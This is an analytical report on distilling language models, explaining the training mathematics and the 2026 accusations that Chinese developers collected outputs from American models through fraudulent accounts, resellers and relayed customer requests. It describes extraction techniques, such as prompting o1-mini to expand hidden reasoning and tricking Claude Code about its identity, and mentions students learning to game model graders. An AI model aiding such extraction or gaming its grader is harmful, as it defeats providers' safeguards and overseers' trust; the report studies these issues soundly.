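A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. In ordinary training, the token that came next in a real text counts as the only right answer. In the original form of distillation, the target is the teacher model's full set of probabilities.

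The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which proposed a way to compress models that were too slow for products with many users. The paper argued that the probabilities a model assigns to wrong answers are informative. A good image classifier gives a photo of a BMW a tiny chance of showing a garbage truck, but an even smaller chance of showing a carrot. A student model trained on these probabilities learns which things resemble each other.

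Training adjusts the student to reduce a loss, which measures how far its probabilities are from the target:

loss = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

Here pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i, qᵢ is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose that the text so far is "She poured the coffee into a" and that only three words can follow:

| Next word | Teacher | Student | Push from full probabilities | Push from the text "cup" alone |
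|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.10 | +0.50 |
| mug | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| bowl | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.30 |

The loss is −(0.6 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.3), or about 1.02. It would fall to its minimum of 0.90 if the student matched the teacher exactly. The last two columns give the target probability minus the student's, which sets the direction and relative size of the change to each word's score. Training on the full probabilities raises the scores of both "cup" and "mug". If the student sees only that the teacher wrote "cup", training lowers the score of "mug", even though the teacher gives "mug" a higher probability than the student does.

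Hinton and colleagues also divided the scores by a "temperature", T, before converting them into probabilities. A higher temperature makes the small probabilities larger and easier to learn from. At T = 2, the teacher's 60, 30 and 10 per cent become about 47, 33 and 19. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, combine this with ordinary training. Apart from a small stabilising term, their loss is:

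loss = (1 − λ) × (−ln q_actual) + λ × T² × (−Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ)

Here q_actual is the student's probability for the actual next token, and λ sets the balance between the two parts. The probabilities in the second part are computed at temperature T, and the factor T² keeps the parts in proportion when T changes. For language models, the simplest settings (λ = 1 and T = 1) worked about as well as any, and they reduce this formula to the first one.

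Hinton and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors. A smaller one made 146 when trained alone, but 74 when it also learned from the large network's probabilities. In another run, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its bias against a digit it had never seen, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities that the large network assigned to "3" on pictures of other digits.

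### Working from text alone

A developer that owns the teacher, or has downloaded an open-weight one, can read all of these probabilities. Customers of a commercial service usually cannot. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, point out that such services hide them, along with the model's training data and design. Customers see only the chosen words, as in the table's last column. Asking the same question a hundred times would produce roughly 60 cups, 30 mugs and 10 bowls, but that is an expensive way to learn about one word. Distillers instead collect answers to many different prompts:

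1. They choose prompts that call for the skill they want. Gudibande and colleagues started with ten factual questions and answers and had ChatGPT generate 6,000 similar pairs.
2. They save the teacher's answers, preferably with its chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes an answer. Some answers are free. Gudibande and colleagues also gathered about 50,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online.
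3. They throw out bad answers. If a mathematics problem has a known numerical solution, a program can reject every answer that gets it wrong.
4. They fine-tune the student, which means training an existing model further so that it gives higher probability to the words in the saved answers.

A commercial model can also help prepare training material. The Center for a New American Security's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes using one to remove duplicates and errors from a dataset. *Issue Brief* (2026), from an American industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, adds that distillers can ask a model to criticise and improve draft reasoning.

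Some distillation happens indirectly, through web pages that contain another model's output. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that the web pages used to train R1's base model included many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says DeepSeek did not add them deliberately. American accusers dispute DeepSeek's account of how it trained its models.

### Using the teacher as a grader

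In reinforcement learning, the student model writes its own answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. CNAS notes that checking that 1 + 2 = 3 takes no skill, but judging whether a large program still has all its features after conversion to another programming language takes a very capable grader. A developer without such a grader can send its student's answers to a commercial model to be scored.

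The method behind R1 shows how scores change a model. The student writes several answers to the same question, and training compares each score with the group's average:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If a grader gives four answers 9, 6, 6 and 3 out of 10, their advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training then makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely. The student does not need to see the teacher's own answers, so it can find methods the teacher would not have used. The developer can also ask the teacher to explain its scores and use the explanations as training text.

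Grading can take a very large number of requests. R1-Zero, R1's forerunner, wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every training step, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. DeepSeek says it scored them with fixed rules, but grading each one separately with a commercial model would have taken millions of requests. A model's marks are also less reliable than fixed rules. Guo and colleagues found that long training against such marks can teach a student to score well without answering better.

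### From copying style to copying reasoning

Early imitations of ChatGPT looked better than they were. Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the imitations' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. On a test of factual questions, however, training on general conversations lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 15. Training on 6,000 targeted examples raised it to 27, close to ChatGPT's 31.

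The crowd workers had mostly been judging style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitation model also did so 81 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for the original model. Using a larger base model improved factual accuracy, coding and problem-solving more than adding imitation data did.

Reasoning models gave distillers better training data, because a long chain of thought shows how to reach an answer. DeepSeek generated 800,000 samples with R1 and used them to fine-tune six open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. The table compares some of the fine-tuned models with R1, GPT-4o and a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning instead. All scores are percentages.

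| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen with reinforcement learning, 32 billion | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

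The smallest student model beat GPT-4o in mathematics but fell far behind it in science and coding. A 32-billion-parameter model trained by distillation scored about 26 points higher on AIME, a mathematics competition, than one trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek owned the teacher model and could collect its complete reasoning without limit, an advantage that customers of a closed model lack.

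Training on another model's output is harder when that model's reasoning is hidden. OpenAI showed only a summary of the reasoning of its o1 models. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024), based at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, tried to train on it anyway in *O1 Replication Journey*. According to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), they asked o1-mini to expand its summaries into full reasoning. They then fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on tens of thousands of examples. The resulting model solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini. A lead of one problem over o1-preview means little, and the model remained well behind o1-mini. The published comparison gives no score for the Qwen model before fine-tuning, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

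In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues tested whether reasoning learned from mathematics would help with other tasks. They selected about 5,000 distilled answers that included reflection and self-correction and translated them into Chinese, which gave them 10,750 examples in the two languages. After they fine-tuned a general 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on these examples, expert ratings of its answers to open-ended planning questions rose from 81.6 to 88.0 on one set and from 77.2 to 87.2 on another.

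The model's factual accuracy stayed at about 10 per cent on an English test and fell on two Chinese tests, from 47.1 to 45.8 per cent on one and from 69.1 to 62.7 per cent on the other. Longer reasoning gave the model more chances to make things up, and it sometimes wrote out imaginary web searches with invented results. The ratings covered only 100 questions, but their contrast with the accuracy scores fits the 2023 finding that a student model can learn a way of answering without learning more facts.

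### How teacher, data and student size interact

Busbridge and colleagues, mostly at Apple, ran a large controlled study with models of up to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens of data. They measured each model's error in predicting text and fitted a formula of this form:

student error = teacher error + m × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

N is the student's number of parameters, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and A, B, α, β and γ are constants estimated from the experiments. A larger student or more data reduces the second term, with diminishing returns. The multiplier m depends on how good the teacher is and how well the student would have done alone. A better teacher lowers the first term but raises m, because it is harder to imitate. Past a certain point, a stronger teacher therefore produces a worse student, an effect known as the capacity gap. The fitted formula predicted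 errors to within about 1 per cent. It always predicts that the student will do worse than its teacher, but a few students in the experiments did better.

Distillation beats ordinary training when a good teacher model already exists and the student's training budget is limited. Ordinary training catches up given enough data and compute, and it works better if the developer has to train a teacher for just one student. Much of the appeal of distilling a competitor's model is that the competitor has already paid to train it. These comparisons used students trained on the teacher's full output probabilities, so training on text alone may save less.

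Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, studied distillation from text. They fine-tuned student models on answers to 7,500 mathematics problems and averaged each model's scores on five tests. They varied the length of the teacher's reasoning in one comparison and the teacher's size in the other.

| Qwen2.5 student | Long reasoning | Short reasoning | Large teacher | Small teacher |
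|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with 3 billion parameters or fewer learned more from short reasoning than from long reasoning, and the smallest also learned more from a weaker teacher. Mixing one long example with every four short ones raised the 3-billion-parameter student's score to 45.9. DeepSeek's smallest student did well with R1's long reasoning, but it trained on more than a hundred times as many examples. Leading Chinese models have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters, so they are unlikely to be too small to learn from an American teacher.

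### Why the student still needs a strong base

Most of a model's knowledge comes from pre-training, in which it learns to predict an enormous body of text. R1's base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. According to CNAS, Epoch AI estimates that R1's fine-tuning data came to 6.4 billion tokens, less than 0.05 per cent as much. Fine-tuning on that scale can teach a model to use its knowledge better, but it cannot supply the knowledge that a weak base model lacks.

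Fine-tuning also takes much less computation than pre-training. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so one pass over 6.4 billion tokens with a 32-billion-parameter student would take about 1.2 × 10^21 operations, or nine hours on 100 of Nvidia's H200 chips at typical efficiency. Pre-training R1's base model would have taken the same chips more than two and a half years. A small company can skip pre-training by starting from someone else's open-weight model, but a developer that wants its own frontier model has to do it.

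Reinforcement learning in which another model grades the student's answers also requires a capable base model, because training can only reinforce answers that the student already produces at least occasionally. In their first attempts, with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, Guo and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. The developer also has to supply the compute for the student to generate its answers.

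It is less clear whether the teacher's safeguards carry over. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep them, and *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) cites two studies in which distilled models often lost their teacher's safety training. But Gudibande and colleagues found that imitating ChatGPT made their models less toxic, and in the study by Huang and colleagues the average score on three safety tests fell only from 94.3 to 93.0. The choice of data probably explains much of the difference, because conversations with ChatGPT include refusals that a student can copy and a dataset of mathematics and code has few.

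### Defences and their cost to honest users

The simplest defence is to hide the chain of thought, as most American developers do. This makes it harder for honest users to see where an answer went wrong. It also doesn't fully protect the reasoning, since the Shanghai team obtained useful reasoning by asking for an expanded summary. Anthropic reports seeing prompts that asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Hiding the reasoning does little to prevent grading, because the student's developer may need only a numerical score.

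Developers can also look for unusual use, such as hundreds of coordinated accounts sending tens of thousands of variations on a request for expert data analysis, even though a single request would be unremarkable. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, recommends watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance.

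Distillers are hard to detect because honest customers can behave in similar ways. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that every method it describes also has benign uses. A university testing a model, for instance, may send thousands of nearly identical prompts. Suppose 100 of a service's 100,000 accounts belong to distillers, and a detector catches 99 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 99 distillers and 999 honest customers.

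Stricter identity checks would reduce such mistakes but make it harder to open an account. Anthropic has already tightened its checks on educational, research and start-up accounts. Monitoring also conflicts with privacy. CNAS notes that Amazon's cloud service promises not to share customers' prompts and answers with model developers, so a developer may be unable to see distillation there.

A third defence, which the NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend, is to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. Researchers call this antidistillation when the altered reasoning stays useful to a reader but makes poor training data. *Hiding in Plain Sight* reports tests in which student models trained on altered reasoning did worse than those trained on the original.

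An early method, antidistillation sampling, changes the teacher model's choice of words as the model writes. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that this method could leave the final answer correct while filling the reasoning with meaningless fragments or sudden switches of language. Measuring only final-answer accuracy would miss that damage. Newer methods are designed to make more fluent alterations, which are also harder for a distiller to spot.

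Altering answers could harm a wrongly flagged customer more than blocking their account would, because the customer may keep relying on bad reasoning without knowing that anything has changed. Distillers can protect themselves better than such customers can. The three agencies say Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures, and anyone with an answer key can discard altered results that are wrong.

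## What are Chinese developers accused of, and how strong is the evidence?

American companies and security agencies accuse eight Chinese developers of unauthorised distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun, Z.AI, the phone-maker Xiaomi, and SenseTime, which makes facial-recognition software. The accusers have given a detailed account of several of these companies secretly collecting outputs from American models on a large scale, but have published much less about which Chinese models those outputs helped to train. Some dates in the US government's fullest statement are also wrong.

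### The accusations up to June 2026

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). In a letter to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026 (Mahmood, 2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences. Just Security reports that OpenAI attributed these methods to DeepSeek employees, and that Google disclosed similar attempts to extract Gemini's abilities the same month.

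On 23 February Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme and write "censorship-safe" replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Moonshot concentrated on coding, data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer, while MiniMax focused on coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

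In April, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, made a similar accusation in a memo, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports on a letter Anthropic sent to two senators, dated 10 June. In it, Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic called this the largest known attack of its kind on the company.

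### The September advisory and Anthropic's second report

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. Their main allegations are these:

- DeepSeek used American models to generate training data for R1 and V3.
- Moonshot used "significant" amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2.
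- Alibaba used Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its models' coding and customer-service dialogue, among other skills.
- MiniMax used Claude and Gemini to improve its M2 model. It also tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into believing it was a MiniMax product.
- StepFun used Claude and several GPT-5 models to improve the coding and agent skills of its Step 4 model.
- Z.AI had collected billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data by mid-2026.

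The agencies also call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek had already said in V3's technical report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published two days later, described campaigns by seven Chinese companies. Every count in the table below comes from Anthropic and is a minimum. The daily averages are calculated from the counts and dates.

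| Company | Period | Exchanges | Average per day | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | before 23 February 2026 | 150,000 | not known | February |
| Moonshot AI | before 23 February 2026 | 3.4 million | not known | February |
| MiniMax | before 23 February 2026 | 13 million | not known | February |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | 640,000 | June |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million | 1.6 million | September |
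| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | 23 million | 250,000 | September |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | 860,000 | September |
| Z.AI | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 3.4 million | 200,000 | September |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 400,000 | 20,000 | September |

The two Alibaba counts overlap, so they cannot be added. The February and September counts add up to about 206 million. If Anthropic counted Alibaba's traffic the same way both times, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges took place after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day. That would mean Alibaba's traffic more than tripled after Anthropic's letter to the senators. Alternatively, Anthropic may have traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba by September.

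Anthropic's September report also makes a new kind of accusation, that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own models' work, and saved some of the exchanges for training. According to the report, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, and DeepSeek singled out users who reached its models through certain coding tools. One relayed conversation came from a user, probably linked to the Chinese military, who was analysing security-camera footage of a single person. Another exposed passwords for a Russian government database.

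Xiaomi allegedly used a different method, answering customers with its own model and then replaying their conversations through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model to collect more conversations.

These methods make the counts harder to interpret. Some exchanges supplied training text, while others were used to grade a Chinese model's answers, clean data or serve a paying customer. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to build its internal systems for developing models, but doesn't make clear whether the total includes that work. A coding agent can send dozens of requests to finish one task, so 151 million exchanges may not have produced 151 million useful training examples.

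### Transfer stations

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, citing national security reasons. Chinese users who want it mostly go through transfer stations, which resell access to American models and hide who the user is. They open many accounts and spread their customers' requests across them. Some stations use false identities, stolen payment cards or stolen login details. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic bans an account, the station replaces it.

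The NSA, CISA and FBI describe other routes, including cloud providers, services that offer many companies' models through a single connection, and premium subscriptions bought in bulk and shared among developers.

A transfer station's operator can also sell its users' conversations. According to Anthropic, many operators save these conversations without permission, and SenseTime bought such transcripts from outside suppliers. A developer that buys transcripts never has to contact the American company, which therefore has little chance of noticing. MiniMax allegedly used a shell company to set up its own transfer station that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

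Many of the customers are not involved in distillation. One reseller that Anthropic investigated served more than a dozen unrelated customers, including someone writing a grant application for research on viruses. Using a transfer station therefore shows that someone wanted to get around Anthropic's regional ban, but not that they were training a rival model.

### What a provider can see

A provider can record each prompt and answer, along with the time, account, network address and payment method. Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns with "high confidence" from network addresses, shared infrastructure and metadata (the technical details attached to each request). In some cases, other companies had seen the same users on their own platforms. The metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, the timing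 of the traffic also matched the company's published product plans.

These clues vary in strength. Shared payment methods and synchronised requests show that the same people control many accounts, but not who those people work for. Network addresses are weak evidence when a transfer station mixes many customers' traffic. Anthropic found that some accounts in the pools Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The count for each company therefore depends on how Anthropic divided the mixed traffic, which it has not explained. Metadata that identifies a particular researcher is much stronger evidence.

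The contents of the requests can be even more revealing, because a company that uses a competitor's model to build its training system lets that competitor read parts of the system. SenseTime allegedly used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. Z.AI allegedly used Claude to clean captured reasoning before training its GLM models.

Providers normally cannot track an answer after it leaves their service. Anthropic says that Alibaba used the collected reasoning to improve Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. But Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max in May 2026, the first month covered by the count of 151 million exchanges, so most of those exchanges came too late to train that model. Alibaba may have started collecting earlier, or it may have used the data for later models in the same families. Anthropic doesn't explain the timing.

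Anthropic has published counts, dates, descriptions of the campaigns and an approximate example of the prompts. It has not published the logs, the account records or the names of the researchers it identified. In the September report it listed web domains and a network address for a dating-app scam, but nothing comparable for distillation. It has a plausible reason to withhold such details, since distillers who knew which signals exposed them could hide those signals. Anthropic says it shares technical details with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. Some of them may have checked its conclusions, but readers can't confirm this.

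The relay allegation would be the easiest to test independently, because Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers hold their own copies of the conversations. An auditor could compare those copies with Anthropic's logs.

Several of these companies probably collected Claude's outputs covertly and on a large scale. The accusations are specific, draw on different kinds of evidence and resemble what OpenAI and Google have reported about their own models. The exact counts and the share of the exchanges used in training are less certain.

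The advisory adds less support than the standing of three security agencies might suggest. It includes no logs or documents and gives no count for any company. The agencies may have had their own intelligence, but their findings may also rest on the same data as the companies' findings. Axios reports that Kratsios promised in April to share intelligence with American AI companies, and Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic championed the government's investigation.

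### Do the dates fit?

The NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek drew on 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. Several of those models did not exist by mid-2025. The table lists eight of the 12 alongside the first DeepSeek model that each could realistically have helped to train.

| American model | Released | First DeepSeek model it could have helped to train |
|---|---|---|
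| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025) |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | updated V3 (March 2025) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | April 2025 | updated R1 (May 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | V3.2-Exp (September 2025) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.2-Exp (September 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025) |

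DeepSeek kept releasing models under the V3 name until December 2025, so it could have used all 12 American models for some version of V3. But R1's last update came in May 2025, before GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5 existed, so DeepSeek could not have used either for R1. The stated period doesn't fit either, because although August might count as "mid-2025", Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September. The simplest explanation is that the agencies merged two lists or meant to write "late 2025".

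The error matters most for the original R1. Of the 12 models listed, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a small version of GPT-4 were available before R1's release. The agencies say DeepSeek sought reasoning abilities, yet they do not list o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time. DeepSeek may still have trained the original R1 on OpenAI's outputs, but the advisory provides very little evidence of this and none that Claude contributed.

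The same document contains other signs of haste. The agencies say that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve M2, but M2 came out in October 2025, before Gemini 3 Pro's release in November. An updated M2 from December could explain the discrepancy. Their list for Moonshot has 18 entries, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes, but two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, are names for the same Google model. Another entry, GPT-oss-20b, is an open-weight model, so using it requires no OpenAI account. These problems don't disprove the main accusation, but the details need support from other sources.

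### Could Claude Fable have trained Kimi K3?

The claim about Fable 5 and K3 first drew attention in July, when Kratsios accused Moonshot of "stealing proprietary US technology". Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked in reply on X, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." He said Fable had become publicly available on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

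Fable was already in use before 12 June, when the US Commerce Department restricted it and Anthropic switched it off worldwide, according to Freifeld. Moonshot therefore had an earlier opportunity to collect Fable's outputs, which Xian's dates omit, and a second one after the shutdown ended, about two weeks before Kimi K3 launched. Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable level territory* (2026) dates the launch to 16 July.

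Two weeks is far too short to build a model of K3's size from scratch, but it is long enough to fine-tune one. With K3's 104 billion active parameters, one pass over a billion tokens of Fable's answers would take about 6 × 10^20 operations, or less than half an hour on 1,000 H200 chips. Preparing the data and testing the result would take days. Xian's reply is a good argument against the claim that Moonshot built K3 out of Fable, but it doesn't rule out the agencies' narrower claim that Fable data went into K3's training.

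The agencies' claim is possible, but Anthropic's report offers little support for it. The report says that the campaigns Anthropic traced targeted Opus-class models, and that only one distillation case involved Fable. The only attempt it describes was by Z.AI, which wanted Fable's cyber skills but gave up because of the model's safeguards. Most of the requests that Moonshot relayed from its customers went to Opus. The agencies may know something that Anthropic left out, but they have published no evidence for their best-known claim about K3.

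### What Chinese documents show

Some of the evidence comes from Chinese developers themselves. In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The documents describe researchers using American models to answer questions, write code and solve hard problems. They also describe companies building software to automate the process and specialist workers preparing the results for training smaller Chinese models.

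Three of the papers show the range. In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on 10,750 examples derived from OpenAI's o1, as described in the previous section. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the material, then trained smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026 Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan described training a smaller model to coordinate several AI agents, using plans produced by GPT-4o. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the answer to one expensive query.

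An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that researchers linked to the Chinese military had trained specialised models on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026). The researchers wanted small models that could run locally with little computing power. The review drew partly on research by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank.

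Open research of this kind differs from the alleged campaigns in that the researchers sign their names, say which American model they used and describe what they did with its answers, so others can check or repeat the work. They also usually collect little data. The Shanghai team's 10,750 examples are less than 0.01 per cent of the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. The published papers contain no sign of fake accounts or attempts to hide who was asking.

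Developers can disclose that they trained on another company's outputs and still break that company's terms. OpenAI restricts the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic has a similar rule. Alibaba's 2025 paper is a difficult case because it described the method openly, but the method was used to improve a direct competitor to OpenAI's models. The paper proves that Alibaba trained some Qwen models on American outputs a year before Anthropic accused it, but not that Alibaba later ran thousands of fraudulent accounts or that its largest models depend on Claude.

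The government documents are also limited as evidence. The manufacturing policy that eight Chinese agencies published in January 2026 supports distillation as a technique, but Reuters found no document instructing companies to distil American models.

### How the accused have replied

The accused companies have said little in public. DeepSeek came closest to an explanation in its R1 paper, where it said that OpenAI's answers got into its training data unintentionally, through web pages. That statement predates Anthropic's accusations and does not address the alleged relaying of customers' requests in 2026.

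Xian made the joke about Guinness World Records in a personal post, not a company statement. The post addressed Fable and K3 but not the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot in February. Freifeld reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June, and Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports the same for September. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) quotes no reply from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Xiaomi either.

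A company's silence is weak evidence of guilt. Lawyers often advise it, and a Chinese company that discussed its use of Claude would be admitting that it relied on an American model, both to its customers and to officials who want independence from American technology. But without a detailed denial, Anthropic's account remains largely unanswered. A company could respond by, for example, letting an auditor inspect its training data or the records of its relayed requests.

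Shen reports that several AI experts called the accusations against Moonshot "political" and "reckless" and complained that officials had offered no evidence. China's commerce ministry has countered that many American companies distil Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

### What the accusers stand to gain

Anthropic competes with every company it has accused, and it has long supported tighter chip controls. In February it argued that distillation strengthens the case for these controls, because people unaware of it would wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that the controls had failed. RANE's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of more distillation attacks* (2026) reports that in the June letter on Alibaba, Anthropic asked Congress to limit China's access to American computing power and to clarify antitrust rules so that American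 developers could share information about distillation.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Fortune (2026) linked the Alibaba dispute to whether a leading developer can defend its advantage. Blaming distillation makes Chinese competitors look less capable, but telling investors that those competitors can copy Claude's abilities cheaply makes Anthropic look like a weaker investment. Anthropic therefore had little commercial reason to invent the problem, though it had reasons to exaggerate how much its competitors depend on Claude.

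The US government wants to justify its chip controls and had trade disputes to negotiate with China. Alibaba was challenging the Pentagon's decision to list it as a Chinese military company the same month Anthropic wrote to the senators. American developers also face lawsuits for training on other people's work, as CyberScoop mentions in its article on the advisory. This makes their complaint look inconsistent, but it doesn't affect whether the fake accounts existed.

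American companies that benefit from distillation or from sales to China have been more cautious about the accusations. Caixin Global reported that in July Nvidia's Jensen Huang published a letter with Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, urging policymakers not to confuse a normal training method with unauthorised data collection. In August Meta released an open-weight model that it had trained partly by distillation.

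## How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

Distillation probably helps Chinese developers stay close to American ones with far less compute, but the public evidence doesn't show that it is the main reason they stay close. A model can learn how to reason or use tools from another model's answers, but it still needs pre-training and the reinforcement learning that now produces many of the largest gains.

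The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "core" of Chinese companies' AI development and "not merely a supplement". An anonymous US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two anonymous people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, telling Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Even SCSP, which wants stronger protection for American models, acknowledges that benchmark scores cannot show how much of a Chinese model's performance comes from Chinese engineering and how much from distillation.

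### The token arithmetic

In February 2026, Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek but did not say how long they were. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the American open model Olmo 3, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for other companies' campaigns. At those lengths, DeepSeek's exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens.

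DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the exchanges would equal only 0.01 to 0.025 per cent of that data. But they would equal 19 per cent of the roughly 800,000 samples that DeepSeek reported using for fine-tuning with R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that those samples were about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion in total. By length, the exchanges would then equal 38 to 94 per cent of the samples, or 23 to 59 per cent using the higher estimate of 6.4 billion tokens.

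The table repeats the calculation for Anthropic's larger counts, using DeepSeek's training data as a yardstick for every company.

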